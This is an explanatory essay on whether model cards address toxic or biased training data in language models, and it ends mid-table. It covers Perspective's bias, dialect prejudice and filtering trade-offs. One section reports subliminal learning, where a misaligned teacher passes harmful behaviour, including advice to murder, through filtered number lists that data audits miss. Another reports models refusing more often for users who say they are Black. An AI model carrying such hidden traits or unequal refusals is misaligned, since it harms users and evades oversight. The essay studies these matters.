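# Are model cards enough to deal with toxic or biased training data in large language models?

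## What is a model card, and what was it meant to do?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a machine learning model. It describes what the model is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and what its known limits are. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, and it became widely used. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that 498 had a card of some kind.

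Mitchell and colleagues used two small, single-purpose models as examples, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected rude comments. Developers now publish model cards with large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, some of it abusive or prejudiced. Whether describing that text in a card helps depends partly on how developers build these models and who reads the card.

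### From text to product

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developer (the person or organisation that trains and releases it) starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to make these predictions from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid unwanted outputs. At release, the developer may keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or may publish the trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

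A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it to make decisions. An affected person is harmed by the model's output or judged on the basis of it, and may never have chosen or used the model. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) calls such people indirect stakeholders. One of its examples is a résumé-screening system that ranks women lower for programming jobs because of biases in its training text. The applicant never uses the system and has no particular reason to know that it has documentation.

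Toxic text is rude, hateful or abusive. Researchers usually identify it with a classifier, a model that sorts or scores text, but classifiers make errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) asked human raters to mark a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Raters must judge how readers will react, so two careful raters can disagree.

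Bias here means a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats groups of people or points of view. Bender and Friedman count such a difference as bias only if it leads to an unfair outcome. Dixon and colleagues usefully separate bias from unfairness. In their example, a classifier gives high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing the word "gay". If a website deletes everything above some score, people there will struggle to discuss anything to do with being gay. If the website uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, the same comments may appear sooner than others, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. If moderators release all comments in one batch, there may be no unfair effect at all. The developer can measure the bias, but whether it causes harm depends on how the deployer uses the scores.

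### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues were concerned that researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face detection, criminal justice software and other systems only after release, once the people affected had reported them. They compared this with car safety, where crash dummies with typical female characteristics were introduced only after researchers had noticed that women were suffering more serious head injuries in side impacts. They proposed testing a model separately on different groups of people, and on combinations of groups, and publishing the results in a model card of one or two pages. The intended readers included engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy.

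One of the two worked examples is a card for the toxicity classifier in Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic.

| Section | What the developer fills in | The Perspective card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type, what licence | Jigsaw, 2017; a convolutional neural network |
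| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses out of scope | Supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters; not fully automated moderation, not judging individuals |
| Factors | Groups or conditions across which performance may vary | Identity terms for frequently attacked groups: sexual orientation, gender identity, race |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and why the developer chose them | "Pinned AUC" (explained below) |
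| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and the reasons for using them | Artificial sentences with identity terms slotted into templates |
| Training data | The same detail as for evaluation data, or a minimum if that is impossible | Proprietary; comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, with crowdworkers' labels |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Scores for version 1 and version 5 |
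| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Jigsaw's stated values; the model ignores a commenter's history, for privacy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | The test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

The training-data section is the least demanding of the nine. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice," because the data may be proprietary or the developer may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. In such cases they ask only for basic details about how groups are distributed in the data, plus anything else that would help readers guess what biases the model has learned. In the section on model details, they also assure companies that a model card need not reveal proprietary training techniques. They never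 directly ask whether the training data contains abusive text, or how much. The closest they come is a general question about what the developer did to reduce risks.

The Perspective card uses this latitude. Its "Training Data" section contains two example sources, the word "proprietary" and a definition of toxicity. The most important fact about this kind of data was in a separate paper by Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw. They trained a research classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and found that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Because the classifier had so few harmless examples to learn from, it treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The card's evaluation section notes that real data often contains disproportionate toxicity aimed at specific groups, and the card cites the paper, so a diligent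 reader could have found the details there.

### What the Perspective card showed, and what it missed

In 2017, Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* reported that Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring model, rated phrases like "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's team had already audited the human raters' labels and checked the model on test data, where it did well. Users found the problem before the team did, and a second audit traced it to the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender.

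An ordinary test could miss this because it averages over all comments. The card's metric is an attempt to look at one group at a time. AUC, on which it builds, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model scores 1.0 and a coin toss 0.5. To get the pinned AUC for a group *g*, testers mix comments that mention the group with an equally large sample of comments in general, and compute the AUC of the mixture:

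pAUC(*g*) = AUC(sample of comments mentioning *g* + equal-sized sample of all comments)

If the model inflates the scores of harmless comments containing "gay", it will rank some of them above toxic comments from the general sample, and the figure drops. On the card, version 1 does poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 performs much more evenly across terms.

Jigsaw's researchers soon found that the metric was flawed. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), they compared version 1 with version 6 on 77,000 template sentences, then deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" and ran the test again. Version 1's figure for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. A companion paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan,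 Dixon and colleagues, 2019), tried a narrower measure, which counts how often a toxic sentence from the rest of the data outscores a harmless sentence that mentions the group. Here are both measures on the same full set of sentences.

| Term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 | Narrower measure, version 1 | Narrower measure, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
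| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The 0.43 next to the pinned AUC of 0.85 means that version 1 usually rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as *more* toxic than a toxic sentence from the rest of the data. The 0.85 alone looks like a mild weakness. Both numbers are correct, and a developer could honestly print either one on a card, but someone deciding whether to let the software delete comments would probably react differently to them.

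Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than the test with template sentences had shown. They used a collection of 1.8 million comments, 450,000 of which raters had labelled for the identities mentioned. Version 6 did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had concentrated its repair work, but much less had changed across comments of all lengths. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no new training examples for those groups. These results justified the card's caveat about its narrow test sentences. *Toxic Bias*, a study of Perspective's multilingual model, found that it gives German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, which a test built from English identity terms could not detect.

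The improvement came from changing the data. In the published experiment, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They chose the passages so that the worst-affected identity terms appeared in harmless text about as often as other words did. AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The sample card recorded the result after the researchers had diagnosed and fixed a specific fault in the training data.

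Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if cards were a standard part of every launch, teams like Jigsaw's might catch such faults earlier. That seems plausible, since the original checks lacked group-by-group testing, but the Perspective card is not an example of a card leading a team to catch a fault earlier.

### What its inventors did not promise

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or not. They described the card as "one transparency tool among many", alongside others such as third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better channels for user feedback.

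"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card should accompany a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits of releasing it outweigh the foreseeable risks. By then, somebody has already decided on other grounds that release is acceptable. A developer who publishes a card instead of doing that review is using it to justify the release, which its inventors never proposed.

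### Datasheets, data statements and system cards

The model card's thin training-data section makes more sense given that a datasheet was supposed to accompany the card. A datasheet records who made a dataset, how, from what sources and for what use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet. Its questions cover everything from why the data was collected to how it is maintained, and they include the one missing from the model card, which is whether the data contains material that might be offensive, insulting or threatening.

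Much of the benefit of a datasheet was supposed to go to the person writing it. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans, so they opposed automating the process. In trials at two large technology companies, they found that product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them through the form. (The model card template keeps its ethical considerations in one section.) Gebru and colleagues still write that datasheets are not "a complete solution" to unwanted bias, because nobody can anticipate every use of a dataset.

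Model cards may be losing their role in making developers reflect on their work. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents a system that writes cards from the files in a model's repository. In a trial on 48 models, over half of the cards were fully correct, and most of the errors in the rest were minor. Such a system helps readers who would otherwise get an empty page, but it also lets developers produce a card without thinking about the data.

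Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed, are similar to datasheets but specific to language. They record whose speech or writing is in a dataset, what dialect it is in, who labelled it and why the curators chose it. Bender and Friedman concede that precise demographic details may be unavailable for text from the web, the source of much pretraining text.

A system card is the longer safety and testing report that leading AI companies publish with a new model. The name was in use by 2022, when Hugging Face's *Appendix* to its guidebook on model cards listed one for the image generator DALL-E 2. These documents are mostly about tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, describes itself as a set of evaluations carried out before deployment. They have also grown from the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues imagined for model cards. The system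 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

### From one use to countless uses

A toxicity classifier returns a number, and each test sentence has a right answer, so a tester can count the errors for each group. A language model returns text of any length on any subject. The same model might draft a job reference and summarise a patient's notes, and a bias that doesn't appear in one task may be obvious in the other. A developer can still test for particular biases, but can't list the relevant factors in advance as Jigsaw could with its identity terms.

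The model's behaviour also changes after pretraining, through post-training and the deployer's instructions. If the model is open-weight, other people can retrain it after the developer publishes the card. Chae and colleagues argue that cards can pass information from the developer to those who later adapt or deploy the model, but cannot allocate responsibility among them.

Even Perspective outgrew its card. By 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their language models' output and to cut harmful training data, according to Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman, a co-author of the model card paper, in an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The card lists support for human moderators as an intended use and rules out fully automated moderation. Letting a classifier decide which documents a language model will learn from is arguably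 closer to the second of these. (Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

### What "enough" would mean

A model card does not change the model it describes, so it can affect harm only through what people do in response. The card must be accurate and specific enough to act on. A warning that a model "may produce biased text" applies to every language model, so it gives nobody a reason to choose a different one. The card must also reach someone who can make a relevant decision, such as an engineer who can still change the data or a deployer choosing between two models. A job applicant rejected by a system that uses the model cannot make those decisions. Finally, the card must lead the decision-maker to do something that reduces the harm. A deployer that responds to a reported bias only by adding a line to its terms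 of service may protect itself, but it does not protect the people the bias affects.

Suppose a newspaper had received a good model card with version 1 of Perspective in 2017. Its editor could have learned that harmless comments containing "homosexual" usually got higher toxicity scores than toxic ones, and kept a human moderator in charge of deletions, which would have been better for gay readers. Given only a pinned AUC of 0.85, the editor might have switched on automatic deletion.

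Calling cards *sufficient* means claiming that this chain holds without other measures, such as a law, an outside audit or a separate programme for cleaning the data. The effects of writing a card count in its favour, such as when a developer discovers a problem while writing it and removes the offending text as a result. If the developer would have removed the text anyway, or did so only because a regulator insisted, the card was just a record. A card can still be worth writing even if it is far from sufficient.

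A developer who has described a risk in a model card might deny responsibility for it, claiming that whoever uses the model afterwards has accepted the risk. How much harm the card prevented does not determine whether that claim is right.

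## How does toxic or biased text in the training data affect a language model?

A language model picks up prejudice from its training text in the same way that it picks up spelling. During pretraining, it takes in a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The average penalty, or loss, over a text of *N* tokens is

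L = −(1/*N*) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to token number *t* after seeing all the tokens before it. The software adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to make the loss smaller. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a sentence is true or fair.

Suppose the training data has ten sentences beginning "People from Dunmarsh are", of which eight continue with "lazy" and two with "friendly". A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 at that point (using natural logarithms). Giving "lazy" 80% and "friendly" 20% lowers the loss to 0.50, the minimum possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80% for "lazy", even if one hostile columnist wrote all eight "lazy" sentences. A deployer can unintentionally make the skew worse by using software that always picks the most probable word, because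 the model will then write "lazy" every time.

A real model uses the same parameters for many similar phrases because it can't keep a separate tally for each one. An association can therefore carry over to sentences that never appeared in the training text, such as a job reference for somebody from Dunmarsh. The probabilities also depend on everything earlier in the passage, so the same model may continue an encyclopaedia entry about Dunmarsh politely and an online quarrel about it rudely.

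### Toxic text from harmless prompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) looked for toxic text in both the training data and the output of early language models. They ran two collections of web pages, each with about eight million documents, through Perspective, and counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By this measure, 4.3% of documents were toxic in the collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and 2.1% in a public imitation of it. OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities from its collection. Even so, at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents came from links shared on r/The_Donald, a forum Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

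Gehman and colleagues then took 100,000 sentences from the public collection, cut each in half and gave the first halves to language models as prompts. They chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so the sentences were much more toxic than the web as a whole, but most of the prompts were harmless. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 toxicity scores, averaged over prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

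| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The 0.50 for GPT-3 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per continuation would produce that figure, because the chance that all 25 were clean would be 0.973^25, or about 50%. Prompts differ, so the true average was probably somewhat higher. At 2.7%, a product that sent a million replies would send about 27,000 toxic ones.

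The language model CTRL takes a label for the kind of text it should write. With the Wikipedia label and no prompt, it was clearly less toxic than the other models, but most of that advantage disappeared when it continued someone else's sentence. So even if you know which kind of text a model is imitating, you can't predict much about how it will respond to a particular user.

The same researchers also trained GPT-2 further on selected documents. Training on non-toxic documents lowered its toxicity probability for harmless prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, still well above zero, while training on toxic documents raised it to 0.77. Since both versions started from the same model, this is good evidence that the data causes the behaviour.

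All of these numbers depend on Perspective. On a sample of 100 continuations by GPT-2, its classifications matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, and classifiers like it tend to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English. The models are also long out of date, and none of them had the post-training that chatbots now get.

### What post-training changes

In a common form of post-training, human raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A rater who sees a slur will mark the answer down, so the model learns not to use slurs in ordinary conversation. But raters judge a few answers at a time, so they can't penalise a pattern that appears only across thousands of answers.

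Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found such a pattern. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

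When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its strongest associations with writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes psychologists had recorded among Americans in surveys since 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain these negative associations.

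The models also made less favorable decisions about people who wrote in the dialect, such as matching them with less prestigious jobs. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) also reports imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a single tweet. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. These artificial trials don't estimate the harm in any real court, but they show that the associations can affect a decision.

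Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what post-training had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives that the model linked with African Americans by name rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of human feedback. But the results fit the researchers' explanation that developers filter out the racism they recognise and raters mark it down, while hardly anybody was checking for prejudice against a dialect. Their paper describes feedback as widening the gap between open and hidden prejudice. The gap did widen, because open prejudice decreased while hidden prejudice stayed about the same.

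### Bias in newer models

The results for newer models are more mixed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that economists found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

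Gao and colleagues think that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the pretraining data and then improved. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had the largest preference for Black names. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the 2,019 pairs of tweets, along with DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three rated the standard English versions as more articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect. So a model can favor applicants with Black names and still rate the dialect that some Black applicants write as less articulate, which a test that swaps only the names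 would miss.

Kondapally and colleagues also showed the models both versions of a tweet side by side, which is closer to what happens when an employer ranks candidates. The differences mostly grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened them further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable associations when race was explicit. Other versions of Llama showed smaller effects in the side-by-side test, so the size of the increase may not carry over to other models. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits and increased it for others.

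*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested salary estimates from five models, most of them fairly old. The researchers completed each of 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions, for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. On average, every model gave the male version a higher salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Keita and colleagues also describe an experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which adding realistic details to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and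 female candidates. Simple instructions to be unbiased didn't prevent these gaps.

Dialect can also affect how cautious a model is. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. They hardly ever refused requests written in African American English or Singaporean English, but they wrote more negatively about subjects such as politics and religion. Haq and Saldías used a single invented phrasing for each dialect, so the effect might come from those particular phrases. Even so, this is another case in which a model behaves differently when it is told a user's identity than when it sees only how the user writes.

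Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents an automated test of whether a model gives opposing political views answers of similar depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and trains Claude to be even-handed in the same sense, which is a reason to discount its own score a little, although two competitors scored higher.

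Post-training has removed or reversed much of the bias that appears when a prompt states a person's race or sex. Models tested in 2026 still showed prejudice against dialect, but most of them were small or from 2024 and 2025. None of the dialect studies covered the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026, which could be better or worse.

### Why describing the data may not predict the behaviour

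A deployer who reads in a model card that the training text contained stereotypes about Black people cannot tell from that whether the model will reject Black applicants more often, even if the description is accurate. GPT-3.5 did reject them more often, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, at least when it saw only names. The deployer needs a test of the finished model on something close to the actual task.

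Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, so a description of the data can also mislead in this way. They called this effect "subliminal learning". They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a properly formatted list and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model with no special preference had no such effect.

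The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers because they had trained it on insecure computer code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still harmful, compared with under 1% for students of teachers that gave harmless answers. A student also gave harmful answers, including some that recommended murder, when it was trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, even though a filter had removed anything suspicious.

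The effect mostly needs a teacher and student that started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and for a squared-error loss the reasoning is short. Suppose a small round of training changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. On any given input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each output is to each parameter. A student with the original parameters, trained to match the teacher's new outputs, will take a step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

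Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and except in rare cases it moves closer. This is true whatever the input is about, which is why lists of numbers can carry a fondness for owls. A student that started with different parameters has a different J, and the argument no longer works.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on a training method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's parameters. The effect vanished when the whole model was trained. It was also fragile. In one test, a student named the wolf 50% of the time when given the same background instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026)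 later corrected part of this by showing that the effect isn't limited to LoRA. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time and a fully trained student 3%. But other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples. A fully trained student could acquire the preference too, though it needed vastly more data, so using a bigger dataset is no protection.

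None of these experiments showed racial prejudice spreading this way from ordinary web pages, and I don't think we should treat subliminal learning as a major source of bias in today's models.

 

Subliminal learning limits what a reader can learn from inspecting data. A datasheet that described the owl experiment's training set as 10,000 lists of numbers would be accurate but useless. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that a standard data audit would not catch the signal. They did find traces of it in how the data changes a model during training, which might lead to a better audit. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where data and models come from. A model card could record this in one line by naming the model that wrote the data.

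### Harms that no single output reveals

If a chatbot uses a slur, the user can see it. The user can delete the sentence, complain or stop using the product, and a journalist can publish a screenshot, much as happened with Perspective in 2017. A warning in a model card adds fairly little here, because people would recognise the problem without it. (It matters more when software passes the output straight to the public and nobody reads it first.)

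Unequal treatment of job applicants is much harder to notice. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it preferred the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. A recruiter who saw only one rejection couldn't tell whether the applicant would also have been rejected under another name. Bias in pay estimates is also hard to see from a single case. Keita and colleagues found that men received higher estimates on average, but the estimates for a single résumé could favour either sex.

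An employer could look for the bias in its own records. If the model invites about half of all applicants and favours one group by 2.12 percentage points, the employer would need roughly 8,700 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical test. It would also have to assume that the groups were equally qualified. Somebody who can run the model twice on the same application, changing only the name, needs about 1,000 pairs. A developer or large deployer can easily do this, but a rejected applicant can't, because he has one application and usually no access to the system.

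Ranking requires even more comparisons. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan. In that study, three models scored sets of 80 equally qualified candidates for a range of jobs, producing about nine million data points.

A warning is therefore most valuable for harms that readers can't see for themselves, but readers can also do least about those harms case by case. Suppose a manager learns from a model card that the model's salary estimates are 2% higher for men on average. When she looks at a single estimate, she still doesn't know whether it is too high, too low or about right. She could hide names and pronouns from the model, but the wording of the résumé may still reveal the applicant's gender. She could correct all the estimates for women, but that might be illegal and the correction would be wrong for many of them.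 Or she could decide not to use the model for setting pay. The warning can protect applicants if it leads to a decision about the whole system, but probably not if managers only try to be careful.

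## What can a developer do about the data, and what does it cost?

A developer can act at almost any point between collecting text and showing a user an answer. Before pretraining, it can filter out documents that a word list or classifier flags, reweight the data by training more on some sources and less on others, or use another model to rewrite offensive passages. During pretraining, it can label toxic text so that the model learns to tell it apart from the rest. Later, it can use post-training, steer the model by changing the numbers inside it as it writes, or check each answer before anyone sees it.

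A deployer has fewer options, particularly if it can only send text to the developer's computers and get text back.

| Measure | Deployer with open weights | Deployer with access only through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or reweighting pretraining data | No, short of training a new model | No |
| Rewriting toxic text | Only in data for further training | Only if the developer offers further training |
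| Labelling toxic text during pretraining | Can use labels the developer built in | Only if the developer supports it |
| Post-training | Yes | Only if the developer offers it |
| Steering | Yes | No, unless the developer offers it |
| Asking for polite output in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Output filter | Yes | Yes |

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) presents a detoxification method that adjusts only the numbers that represent the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A deployer avoids the cost of retraining but needs access to those numbers, which an ordinary text interface doesn't provide.

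### What a word list removes

Google trained its T5 model on C4, a public collection of web pages from April 2019. The makers of C4 dropped every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents. This was 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page presumably has more chances to include a listed word.

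The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 31% were in groups with largely sexual content. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, including some about same-sex marriage.

According to estimates from an automatic dialect classifier, the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of what remained. The classifier was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages, but its errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. A model trained on C4 therefore gets few ordinary examples of African American English.

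The list also left prejudice in the data, since prejudiced text needn't contain a rude word. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A model based on T5 showed the same preference when it had to choose between ethnic groups in questions such as who was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues didn't prove that the text caused the preference. They found that the gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a developer might reduce this bias by reweighting its sources. But they thought it would be very hard to control many biases at once in this way. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes several automatic methods for choosing the weights, but developers mainly use them to improve general performance.

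Dodge and colleagues, who included Margaret Mitchell of the model card paper, recommended against using word lists to filter web text. Their work shows how documentation can expose a fault that a dataset's makers missed, though it came too late for the models already trained on C4.

### What a classifier removes

A classifier considers more than single words, so it should make fewer crude mistakes. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For the toxicity experiments, they used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list and removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. They then fine-tuned each model on the same tasks, so any consistent difference had to come from pretraining.

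The stricter the filter, the less toxic text the models produced, but the worse they were at recognising it, which matters to a company that wants to use a model to moderate comments. Answers to questions unrelated to toxicity also got worse. Removing all text rated above 0.95 for toxicity, or 2% of the data, made almost no difference to the average score. Removing everything above 0.5 (24% of the data) lowered it by 2.0%, and removing everything above 0.3 (39%) lowered it by 2.7%. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of data that looked *least* toxic, the average rose by 1.7%, and the resulting model was the best of all at recognising toxicity.

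Longpre and colleagues suggest that the stricter filters may have hurt performance simply by leaving less text. Having less text can't be the whole explanation, because a filter for low-quality writing improved the average even when it removed more than half of the data. The toxicity filter probably also removed useful text. Books, for instance, scored high for both quality and toxicity. Leaving them out of another dataset, the Pile, reduced measured toxic output by 6.2% but lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%.

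Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared filtering the data with filtering the output. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, again using Perspective to remove documents. To filter the output, they generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

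| Training data | Output filter | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
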